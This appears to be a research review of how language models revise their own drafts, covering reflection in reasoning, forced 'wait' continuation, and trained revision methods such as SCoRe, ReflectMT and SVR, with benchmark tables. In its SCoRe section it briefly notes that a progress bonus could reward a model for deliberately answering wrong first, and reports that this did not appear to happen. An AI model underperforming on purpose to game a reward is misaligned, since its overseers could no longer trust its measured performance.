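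Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes to their own writing, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and self-preference would produce the opposite pattern. Of the 39 reasons models gave for rejecting fixes to their own drafts, 38 described a flaw in the edit, such as a broken rhyme scheme in a limerick, and one expressed a preference for the original.

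This suggests that reluctance to accept corrections is not a major obstacle when the fault is clear, at least for the four mid-tier models in the test. But the sample could not rule out a modest effect, and the other models varied greatly in how strict they were. The experiment also did not test judgments of overall quality, where self-preference is best documented. Those judgments, such as whether an essay's argument has become more convincing, are much less definite than whether its title is in angle brackets.

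One response to biased judges is to test them before letting them choose between versions. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of texts in which one had a deliberate fault, such as an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. They selected the judge with the highest score on its worst type of fault. That judge then guided a single revision, which replaced the draft only if it scored higher. Over six open-ended benchmarks, the resulting text won 59.0% of comparisons with ordinary output for Qwen3-8B and 57.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, where 50% would mean no difference. The method also carried lessons from accepted revisions over to later tasks, so not all of the gain comes from revising the current draft.

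## What does a model do with extra thinking when it revises?

A reasoning model uses much of its extra thinking to recheck an answer it already has, and it usually keeps that answer. On mathematics problems, rechecking fixes some wrong answers but uses many tokens. Nearly all of this evidence comes from thinking within a single call, so it applies less directly to a second call that shows the model a finished draft, especially if the model wrote the draft without thinking.

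### How often the answer changes

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate language model marked every line of the thinking that gave a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of 426 marks. The researchers counted everything after the first such answer as reflection and compared each answer with the next.

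In more than 90% of cases, the models repeated their previous answer, right or wrong. Most models replaced a wrong answer with a right one in less than 2% of cases. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, and the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a model that is already right has nothing to fix. The share of wrong first answers that the model eventually fixes is more informative. Another of the paper's experiments gives a rough estimate of this share. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to monitor Qwen3-8B's thinking and end it at the first possible answer. The last column of the table shows the estimate, which is the accuracy lost by stopping early divided by the share of answers that were wrong at that point.

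| Problems | Accuracy, stopped at first answer | Accuracy, full thinking | Tokens saved by stopping | Wrong first answers fixed, minus flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 49.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 36.5% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 28.7% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 23.2% | 17% |
| OlympiadBench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 28.4% | 14% |

By this estimate, further thinking corrected about a fifth of the wrong first answers on average, and more than half on MATH-500, the easiest set. The true shares are probably a little lower, because the small model could misidentify an intermediate result as an answer and end the thinking too soon.

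The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. On MATH-500 they reached an answer early and then rechecked it, while on AIME they needed more of their thinking to reach any answer. On hard problems, models therefore use a larger budget largely for the first attempt. This fits the equal-compute experiments, where extra tokens mostly helped models finish.

### Turning reflection up and down

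Models tend to reflect more on questions that are difficult for them, so comparing answers with more and less reflection gives weak evidence of whether reflection helps. In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by varying the amount of reflection on the same questions. They divided the thinking into steps at each blank line and labeled a step as reflection if it contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me check". They then calculated the average difference between the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes the next token, at the start of reflection steps and at the start of other steps. Subtracting this difference from the activations whenever a new step begins makes reflection rarer, and adding it makes reflection more common.

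The table shows the effects of the strongest reduction tested and of an increase, averaged over ten runs. The first two models are smaller ones that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Model and benchmark | Normal accuracy | Less reflection: accuracy | Less reflection: tokens | More reflection: accuracy | More reflection: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 90.1% | −1.8 points | −49% | +0.2 points | +124% |
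| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 86.0% | −3.8 points | −32% | +0.9 points | +50% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 95.2% | −0.1 points | −43% | −0.3 points | +185% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, MATH-500 | 91.4% | −2.2 points | −32% | +0.4 points | +75% |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5% | −0.1 points | −32% | −0.1 points | +52% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 93.1% | −0.3 points | −21% | 0.0 points | +33% |

QwQ-32B, the strongest of the three, lost almost no accuracy when it reflected less. The paper's headline result, a 43% reduction in tokens with no real loss of accuracy, comes from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on GSM8K. The same setting lowered that model's accuracy by 2.2 points on the harder MATH-500 problems, so some of its reflection was useful there.

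More reflection never raised accuracy by as much as one point, even in the two cases where it more than doubled the number of tokens. This is the most direct evidence that extra checking, as opposed to extra tokens to finish a solution, has little value on these benchmarks.

Yan and colleagues also found that models tend to reflect when they are uncertain. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B tended to be less sure of its next token in the steps just before a reflection than in other steps, although its uncertainty overlapped widely between the two groups. They then tried to predict from the same activations whether an answer was correct. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B but only 0.56 for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B makes so few errors on GSM8K that its score is only a rough estimate, but the score gives little reason to think that the model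 reflects mainly when it is wrong.

Yan and colleagues found that reflection made up a larger share of R1-Distill-Llama-8B's tokens on MATH-500 (35.9%) than on the easier GSM8K (23.2%). They define reflection more broadly than Kang and colleagues, whose findings theirs seem to contradict. They include doubts that a model raises before it has any answer, which are probably more common on hard problems. Kang and colleagues count only what follows an answer, which is closer to revising a draft.

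### Does self-correction predict a right answer?

Self-correction is much more common in thinking models than in ordinary ones, but it is only a modest sign that the answer is right. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label nine kinds of behavior in 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six benchmarks of text and image questions. A response counted as self-correcting if the model revised an earlier step or claim. This happened in about 21% to 55% of the thinking models' responses, depending on the benchmark, and in 3% to 15% of the ordinary models' responses.

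Responses with self-correction were right more often than those without it, by 12.4 percentage points on text questions and 20.1 on image questions. The difference was much larger for responses whose confidence matched the strength of their reasoning, at 79.6 points on text and 72.2 on images, but thinking models produced such responses no more often than ordinary models did. Thinking models expressed doubt much more often, and responses that expressed doubt were right less often, by 13.9 points on text and 16.1 on images.

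These comparisons don't separate the value of self-correction from the difficulty of the question, because a model that corrects itself has usually run into trouble. To separate the two, Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. Among answers to the same problem, those with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often for the thinking version and 8 points more often for the ordinary one. Self-correction seems to matter most after a mistake, since among responses in which GPT-4o had found at least one fault in the reasoning, it was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a correct final answer.

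GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labeled the responses, so it may have been more likely to identify a correction, or well-judged confidence, in a response that reached that answer. Nyandwi and colleagues do not claim that self-correction causes the higher accuracy.

The link also weakened in larger models. Among Qwen3 models that answer questions about images, the difference fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the largest thinking model corrected itself in 61% of its responses. The thinking budget's benefit for editing translations also shrank as model size increased.

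Whether thinking helped models recover from mistakes depended on the task. When GPT-4o found a fault in the reasoning on MATH-500, thinking models reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, thinking models recovered less often than ordinary models (11.1% versus 24.5%) and had lower accuracy overall. Nyandwi and colleagues suggest that success on this test depends more on quickly recognizing an argument's form than on long calculation.

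### Planting errors in a model's own work

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it didn't check. Researchers can study the difference by planting errors that the model should be able to recognize.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then altered a detail, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own output. In one problem, a worker earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B used the wrong rate for one more sentence, then wrote that the problem gave 1.2 and corrected the calculation.

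| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, after planted error | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, after planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
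| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, recovered best. R1 is also by far the largest model in the test, so its training may not fully explain its lead. QwQ's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 66.4% to 24.0% when it had to continue another model's altered text. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ begins to check itself only when the text is in its usual style. They also warn that planted errors may be easier to notice than real ones, since many planted errors, like Eliza's overtime rate, contradict the question.

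*Self-Correction Bench* tests whether it matters who appears to have made the error. It places the same wrong statement either in the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message. The "blind spot" measures how much worse the model does when the error is its own:

```
blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply
                  / accuracy with the error in the user's message)
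```

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. If it reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% when it is its own, its blind spot is 75%. The average for 14 non-reasoning models was 64.5%, so they often failed to correct their own errors even though they could correct a user's. In reasoning models, the blind spot was small or even negative.

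This test included two of the Qwen-3 models from the translation study, each run with thinking on and off. When its own reply contained an error, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without thinking and 84.3% with it. Qwen3-32B went from 4.5% to 89.4%. Adding "Wait" after the error with thinking off had nearly the same effect, raising the rate to 86.8% for Qwen3-14B and 79.3% for Qwen3-32B. Thinking therefore made these models far more likely to act on an error they could recognize.

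Errors that models make on their own are much harder to fix. In the benchmark, models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes they had made and left uncorrected, even when those mistakes were moved into the user's message. A second call like the one in the translation study already puts the draft in the user's message, so it should avoid most of the blind spot. Thinking can then improve the draft further only if it helps the model find errors it would otherwise miss even in a user's message.

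### Forcing a model to continue

Inserting "wait" when a model is about to stop tests whether more thinking would have helped. A single insertion lowered 55 of the 64 translation scores that Li and colleagues compared, but the size of the loss depends on the metric and the model family. The table averages the changes over budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and puts both COMET metrics on a 100-point scale.

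| Models | GRB | GRF | COMET-22 | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen-3 models | −0.06 | −0.12 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| Two Cogito models | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

The Qwen-3 models lost more than a point on COMET-22, about twice the difference at which people agree with that metric 80% of the time, but their Gemini scores hardly moved. The Cogito models' COMET scores barely changed, while their Gemini scores fell more than those of the Qwen-3 models. Forcing these models to continue was clearly not worthwhile, but whether a reader would notice the harm is less clear.

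Inserting "wait" lengthened the thinking by an average of 93 to 296 tokens, depending on the model and budget. Li and colleagues suspect that these tokens added noise and repetition, but they did not examine them. They inserted "wait" only during direct translation, so they did not test how it affects editing.

On other tasks the results are mixed. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, an ICLR 2026 blog post, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul revisited the method with different model families, ordinary models and other keywords. They report that it helps in some cases but not in others. *Does Thinking More always Help?* describes early gains followed by a decline, and attributes the pattern to answers becoming more variable as thinking gets longer. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) likewise note that pushing a model to think longer can raise accuracy at first, then lower it and make the model unstable.

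Models that already check themselves seem to gain the least from extra thinking. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that forcing models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to continue, up to 20 times, almost always gave worse results than leaving them alone on tests of mathematics, science and coding. In one example, the model restarted twice and reached the same correct answer both times. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that forced thinking left a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model about as accurate as before and could make a 70-billion-parameter one worse.

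Training also affects how many insertions a model can handle. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared versions of one 7-billion-parameter model with different final training. One version still performed well with two, four or six insertions but dipped at eight, while another version's performance declined throughout.

A model that has learned to stop early might be expected to benefit most from extra thinking. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. The trained model rarely wrote much more than that, even when it was allowed 64,000. The researchers then forced it to continue up to four times.

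| Benchmark | Change with room for 64,000 tokens | Change with room for 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0.0 points | −36.1 points |
| GPQA (science) | +2.7 points | −51.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | +5.0 points | −5.1 points |

With a large token budget, forcing helped a little in science and coding but not at all on AIME, where the model scored about 30 points below its untrained version. With only 4,000 tokens, forcing made results much worse, probably because the model reached the limit before it could restate its answer.

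These experiments suggest that "wait" helps most when a model would not otherwise check its work, has made an error it can recognize, and has enough tokens left to finish. The ordinary models in *Self-Correction Bench* met all three conditions, but a reasoning model that has already checked its answer several times usually does not.

### From one call to two

How far these findings apply to revision depends on whether the model reasoned before writing its draft. In the solutions that Kang and colleagues studied, the model had already reached an answer by reasoning before it began to reflect. In the translation study, the model had its first chance to reason about the text in the second call, so its thinking may have been closer to a first attempt than to a recheck, and could be more productive than the 90% confirmation rate suggests. Revising a draft written with thinking is closer to what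 Kang and colleagues studied. On RefineBench, for example, DeepSeek-R1 produced much shorter thinking once it had a first answer to revise.

The request to revise also matters. A model that reflects within a single call can keep its answer, while one given a revision prompt is usually asked for something better. A sentence, unlike a mathematical answer, can also be reworded without becoming wrong. Extra thinking may therefore lead a model to over-edit a translation, as in the study by Marmonier and colleagues, instead of harmlessly confirming it.

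When a model revises its draft in a second call, the prompt usually includes the draft but not the thinking that produced it. A model checking a mathematical answer may have to solve the problem again, because it cannot check its original reasoning for the mistake. This matters less in translation, where the model can compare the draft directly with the source.

If Li and colleagues kept the thinking that their models wrote while editing, they could label each passage by whether the model compares the draft with the source, proposes a change or confirms existing wording. They could then count how many of the proposed changes improved the translation. If the tokens between 500 and 1,000 were mostly confirmation, that would help explain why the scores almost stopped rising in that range.

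## Can training or a separate checking step make revision work?

Training can make revision worthwhile, at least in mathematics and coding, and much of the benefit comes from teaching a model to leave correct answers unchanged. A checking step can help in the same way, by letting a system keep a good draft and discard a bad revision. It is still unclear whether a model that has learned to revise revises better with a larger thinking budget. Among the trained systems in this section, only the DRT translation models have published results at a range of thinking budgets, and those models translate directly.

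### Why copying corrections fails

An obvious way to teach a model revision is to train it to imitate corrections of wrong answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two versions of this idea in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) before developing their own method, SCoRe. The first, STaR, used only the model's own successful corrections. The second paired the model's wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. For each version, they also tried adding examples in which a right answer stays right.

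The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH-500, with the published figures converted into fix and flip rates.

| Training | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR, successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Pairs, wrong to right only | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
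| Pairs, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

After training on successful corrections alone, the model turned right answers into wrong ones as often as before, probably because every example contained a change. Adding examples in which a right answer stayed unchanged made this less common, but in the paired version the model stopped correcting wrong answers as well as changing right answers to wrong ones.

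A less visible problem with imitation is that the examples also contain the mistakes the model made before training, and training changes which mistakes it makes. As training went on, the paired version got better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This solves the problem of outdated mistakes, since the model always practices on answers it has just written. But when Kumar and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a model to make two attempts, it again learned to leave its first answers unchanged. It could get just as much reward in training by writing the best possible first answer and repeating it.

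SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalizes the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. The model therefore can't succeed by improving its first answer, and has to learn to make useful changes. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress:

```
reward for the second answer = r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1)
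```

Here *r_1* and *r_2* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, correcting a wrong answer scores 3 points, keeping a right answer scores 1, staying wrong scores 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one scores −2. The bonus could reward a model for getting its first answer wrong on purpose, but it does not seem to have had that effect, since first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without it.

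The paper's headline figure for MATH-500 is a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, because revision went from lowering accuracy by 11.2 points to raising it by 4.4. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe improved from 52.4% on its first attempt to 64.6% on its second. There, most of its advantage over the untrained model came from correcting more wrong answers.

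Both stages contributed. Without the first stage, the gain from revision on MATH-500 fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. A model trained only to answer once did slightly better on its first attempt (61.8%) than the model trained to revise, but got worse when it revised (59.4%). A developer choosing between the two models would therefore get 61.8% from one call or 64.4% from two, a much smaller difference than the headline figure.

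SCoRe did better when combined with voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while a vote among 16 attempts that had each been revised once raised it by 10.5. This result is more favorable to revision than most equal-compute results for untrained revision, but the comparison matches the number of solutions rather than tokens and leaves out the compute used to read each draft.

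Kumar and colleagues trained and tested SCoRe on a single round of revision and did not vary the thinking budget. In the later experiment by Jeon and colleagues, SCoRe did worse than two methods that start again without the draft.

### Learning to revise while thinking

ProActive Self-Refinement (PASR) trains a model to revise before it has finished its answer. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models mark passages of their thinking where they correct an error, add a missing detail, improve the method or return to the question. This backtracking happens within one call, so it is only indirect evidence about revising a finished draft.

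To reward useful changes, the researchers compare each answer that contains refinements with the average of several ordinary answers to the same question. The model gains a point if the refined answer is clearly better and loses a point if it is clearly worse. It loses half a point if there is little difference, which discourages needless revision. The full reward also includes scores for accuracy and correct formatting.

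Rewarding every refinement, instead of only the useful ones, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average over ten benchmarks from 61.7 to 56.2, close to its score without training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Prompt to refine while thinking | 40.2 | 51.4 |
| Imitation of refined answers | 57.0 | 52.6 |
| SCoRe, retrained on the same data | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| PASR | 61.7 | 69.1 |

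PASR used 8.4% more tokens than ordinary answers on Qwen2.5-7B but 41.6% fewer on Qwen3-8B, where the gain was larger. However, Han and colleagues did not test different thinking budgets. Their main comparison lacks a model trained on the same questions for accuracy alone, so some of the gain could come from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Another PASR result is hard to reconcile with the benchmarks. In a sample of 384 questions, the original model answered 267 incorrectly, and PASR got 235 of those right. This implies that accuracy rose from about 30% to almost 90%. The average benchmark gain was at most 8.2 points, so the sample can't be typical of the benchmarks.

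Training Qwen2.5-7B with SCoRe made it worse. The training data was about 40,000 general questions, many of them open-ended, whereas SCoRe was designed for problems whose answers a program can check. SCoRe's original results may not carry over to other kinds of training data.

Lovish Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for Parallel-Distill-Refine (PDR), their method in which a model works from a summary of several drafts. Standard training for reasoning rewards one long line of thought, so a model may be poorly prepared to work from a summary. The conference abstract reports that PDR gained 11% on AIME 2024 and 9% on AIME 2025 over a single attempt with the same sequential budget. These figures do not measure what the training added, or whether the trained model would gain more from a larger budget.

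### Translation models trained to think

The main evidence that training changes how much a translation model gains from its thinking budget comes from Li and colleagues' tests of the three DRT literary translation models. The table gives each model's GRB score and additional literary score at budgets of 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens, both on new sentences from MetaphorTrans, the collection used to train the models, and on other literary paragraphs.

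| Model and material | Literary score at 100 | At 500 | At 2,000 | GRB at 100 | At 500 | At 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRT-7B, MetaphorTrans | 75.1 | 80.8 | 80.9 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| DRT-8B, MetaphorTrans | 71.8 | 77.7 | 78.4 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| DRT-14B, MetaphorTrans | 76.9 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DRT-7B, other paragraphs | 65.1 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 67.8 | 63.0 | 59.9 |
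| DRT-8B, other paragraphs | 58.1 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 68.1 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| DRT-14B, other paragraphs | 67.9 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 74.1 | 71.3 |

On MetaphorTrans, all three models gained more than five points on the literary score as the budget rose from 100 to 500 tokens. Their scores then leveled off, and so did their token use, which averaged 473 to 514 even with a budget of 2,000. Li and colleagues conclude that training taught the models how much thinking the task needs.

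Part of this rise has a simpler explanation. These models learned to write nearly 500 tokens of reasoning, so a cap of 100 cuts off most of it. About four-fifths of DRT-7B's gain came from raising the cap from 100 to 200. The curve may therefore largely reflect the harm done by cutting the reasoning short. Since 100 was the lowest budget tested, the results do not show whether the models translate better with thinking than without it.

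On the other paragraphs, from a set of 187, a larger budget lowered every model's GRB score by six to eight points, while DRT-14B's literary score rose by almost six. DRT-7B used over 900 tokens per paragraph at the highest cap, so it did think longer. Results for the 43 whole documents vary even more. DRT-14B's GRF score rose from 57.5 to 79.2, while DRT-7B's fell from 76.1 to 69.0.

### Training the second pass away

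*ReflectMT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses revision to train a translation model but skips revision when the model is in use. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B to write a translation, a critique, a decision about whether to revise, and a final version. The first training examples came from two models, one that translated and one that scored the translation and suggested changes.

The model then went through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage rewarded the average quality of the first and final translations, along with accurate critiques and real improvements. The second stage counted only the first translation's quality and gave less weight to critique and improvement. When someone uses the finished model, software stops it after the first translation.

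These are the results for English to Chinese on the WMT24 test set, scored by GPT-4o from 0 to 100 without a human reference.

| Training so far | First translation | Final translation | Tokens, first only | Tokens, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 80.82 | 83.15 | 38 | 324 |
| First stage | 83.39 | 84.55 | 41 | 298 |
| Second stage | 86.16 | 86.19 | 48 | 351 |

After the second stage, the model's first translations were better than the final translations from earlier versions, and revising them added almost nothing. In a separate set of 2,000 sentences, the share the model chose to revise fell from 28.9% to 0.7%. SCoRe was designed to prevent this outcome, where a model gives a strong first answer and then makes no corrections. The outcome is useful for a translation service, though, because customers get the better text without waiting for a critique.

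Kunquan Li and colleagues say that the model learned to use what reflection had taught it in its first translation. Their comparisons partly support this. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model's first translations scored 79.73 on the researchers' own test set, compared with 78.62 for a version trained only to translate directly. The second stage raised the score to 82.55, but they do not report giving the direct version a comparable second stage. Additional training on first translations might have produced much of that gain without any reflection.

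The fall in revisions, from 295 to 12 among the hardest sentences, also doesn't show that only 12 still needed work. The second stage reduced the reward for improving a translation, so the model had less incentive to revise even when a revision would have helped.

The finished ReflectMT model compares well with much slower reasoning models. On WMT24, DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.61 when it translated, critiqued and revised, using 1,069 tokens per sentence. In a blind test, two bilingual researchers rated translations of 150 sentences and gave ReflectMT an average of 91.34, compared with 89.99 for DeepSeek-R1 with reflection.

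The same experiments provide limited evidence of what critique adds for a model that already thinks. With the structured critique, Qwen3-8B's score on WMT24 rose from 82.56 to 85.92, a larger gain than any Qwen-3 model made in the two-call study. But its MetricX error score improved by a negligible 0.08 points on a 25-point scale. The researchers didn't vary the thinking budget for any of these models.

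### Teaching a model when to stop

Self-Verifying Refinement (SVR) trains a model to judge each of its answers and decide whether to try again. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B end every answer with a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdict is "Correct" and the confidence is at least 0.85, the software returns the answer. Otherwise, the model tries again with a prompt containing the problem, the draft and its own assessment, for up to ten attempts in total.

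Part of the training reward is for the assessment. If *c* is the confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward has four parts, each with its own weight:

```
+ 1 − (c − y)²   confidence that matches the result
− c              if the verdict is "Correct" but the answer is wrong
+ 1              if the verdict is "Incorrect" and the answer is wrong
+ c              if the verdict is "Correct" and the answer is right
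```

The model has none of this when it answers a new problem. Training also rewards the model for answering correctly, fixing wrong answers and keeping right ones, and penalizes it for changing right answers to wrong ones. The model always makes three attempts during training, so it practices revising even when its early judgments of its answers are poor.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

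| Method | Attempts per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1 | 42.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 42.7% |
| SVR training limited to one attempt | 1 | 47.1% |
| SVR model, best fixed stopping point | Same for every problem | 45.0% |
| Murphy, the best competing revision method without outside feedback | 10 | 48.8% |
| Revision with each draft's true score in the prompt | 10 | 51.9% |
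| SVR with its own stopping rule | 2.99 on average | 56.3% |

The SVR model was scored in two ways, with the same training and the same way of generating answers. It reached 45.0% at best when it stopped after the same number of attempts on every problem, and 56.3% when it used its own verdicts to choose which answer to keep. That choice accounts for the 11.3-point difference, which is the clearest measurement in this section of what checking adds beyond more tokens.

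On GSM8K, the model reached a right answer in at least one of ten attempts on 92.5% of the problems, but its tenth answer was right on only 73.6%. With its stopping rule it scored 81.3%, which is less than half the improvement it would have made by always choosing a right answer when one of the attempts had produced it.

SVR's judgment is still unreliable. It accepted an answer before the tenth attempt on 86.3% of problems, and about a third of those answers were wrong. Raising the confidence threshold did not help, because the model then sometimes revised a correct answer into a wrong one.

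SVR also did well against voting. It used about 8,560 tokens per problem, including the prompts. A vote among five answers used 8,800 tokens and scored 52.9%, and a vote among ten used 17,500 and scored 56.4%. However, the answers came from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which scored 4.4 points lower on a single attempt than the model given SVR's one-attempt training. Voting with the stronger model might have narrowed the gap.

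Almost a third of SVR's gain over the untrained model comes from one benchmark, Countdown, where the model combines a few numbers to reach a target. Accuracy there rose from 52.9% to 83.9%. A model can check such an answer by doing the arithmetic, so Countdown fits Kamoi and colleagues' exception for answers that are easy to verify. SVR's gains on the other six benchmarks were smaller. Chen and colleagues varied the number of attempts but not the thinking budget for each attempt.

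### Checkers for proofs

Checking a proof is harder than checking an answer to a sum, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), self-refinement assumes a "generation-verification gap", meaning that a model can judge an answer better than it can write one. If a model can't verify its own work, it has no reliable basis for revising it.

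In 2025, Huang and Yang combined verification and refinement in a pipeline for International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Using this pipeline, leading commercial models solved problems at gold-medal level, according to *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025). This shows that the complete system worked, but to measure what verification contributed, researchers would need to compare the pipeline with spending the same number of tokens on fresh proofs and choosing among them in a simpler way.

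*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. The model writes a proof and an analysis of the proof's weaknesses, then receives both and tries to fix the problems it identified. On problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, the researchers ran 32 separate chains per problem, each with up to eight versions of the proof, for a total of up to 256 proofs per problem.

Average proof quality rose substantially as the limit increased from one version to eight. This gain combines the effect of the self-analysis with that of the additional tokens, which gave the model more chances to find a good argument. A second result isolates the checking better. When the model used its own scores to choose the best of the 32 final proofs, the chosen proofs were significantly better than the average. Random choice would not have beaten the average, so the scores must have carried information about proof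 quality.

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. *M2F* (2026) uses Lean in a system that translates mathematical texts into formal code. A model proposes a small change to a file, and the system keeps the change only if Lean's output shows a strict improvement, such as fewer errors.

This rule sets the flip rate in the break-even formula to zero for whatever Lean measures. A bad proposal uses tokens but does no lasting damage, so even a model that rarely finds a fix can make progress. However, Lean can't confirm that the formal statement means the same as the textbook sentence. Lean is also external feedback, so *M2F* does not show that a model can correct itself unaided.

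*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, describes a wider shift from free-form self-critique toward refinement that relies on verified or structured signals. According to the survey, this shift made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

### Restating the task instead of criticizing the answer

In Self-Thought, the method in *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the model answers a question, writes a structured restatement of the task instead of a critique, and then answers again using the restatement. The restatement lists the key values and rules, describes a more general version of the problem and sets it up as a Python exercise, without solving it.

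The tests used two years of AIME problems and three puzzles: using four numbers to make 24, sorting words, and finding a checkmate in one move. The table shows average accuracy over the five tasks after one round, with Self-Refine for comparison.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
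| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

The largest gains were on puzzles with explicit rules. GPT-4o-mini rose from 38.8% to 87.8% on the game of 24 and from 55% to 100% on word sorting. The two reasoning models gained much less, perhaps because they already work out the rules of a problem while they think. On AIME 2024, o3-mini solved two more problems out of 30, while DeepSeek-R1 corrected three wrong answers but also changed three correct answers to wrong ones.

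It is doubtful whether this counts as revision. The formal description of the method includes the first answer in the final step, but the prompt printed in the paper includes only the question and the restatement. If the experiments used that prompt, the second answer is a new attempt with better instructions. That would also explain why the method rarely changes a right answer to a wrong one on word sorting, where a clear procedure leads to the same result every time.

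The restatement itself seems to matter. A version that replaced it with an ordinary summary, and used a similar number of calls, did significantly worse on AIME. Wan and colleagues also compared Self-Thought with a vote among three or five answers and found that Self-Thought usually did as well or better. But they matched the number of samples to the number of correction rounds, and each round of Self-Thought takes two calls, so Self-Thought made more calls than the vote.

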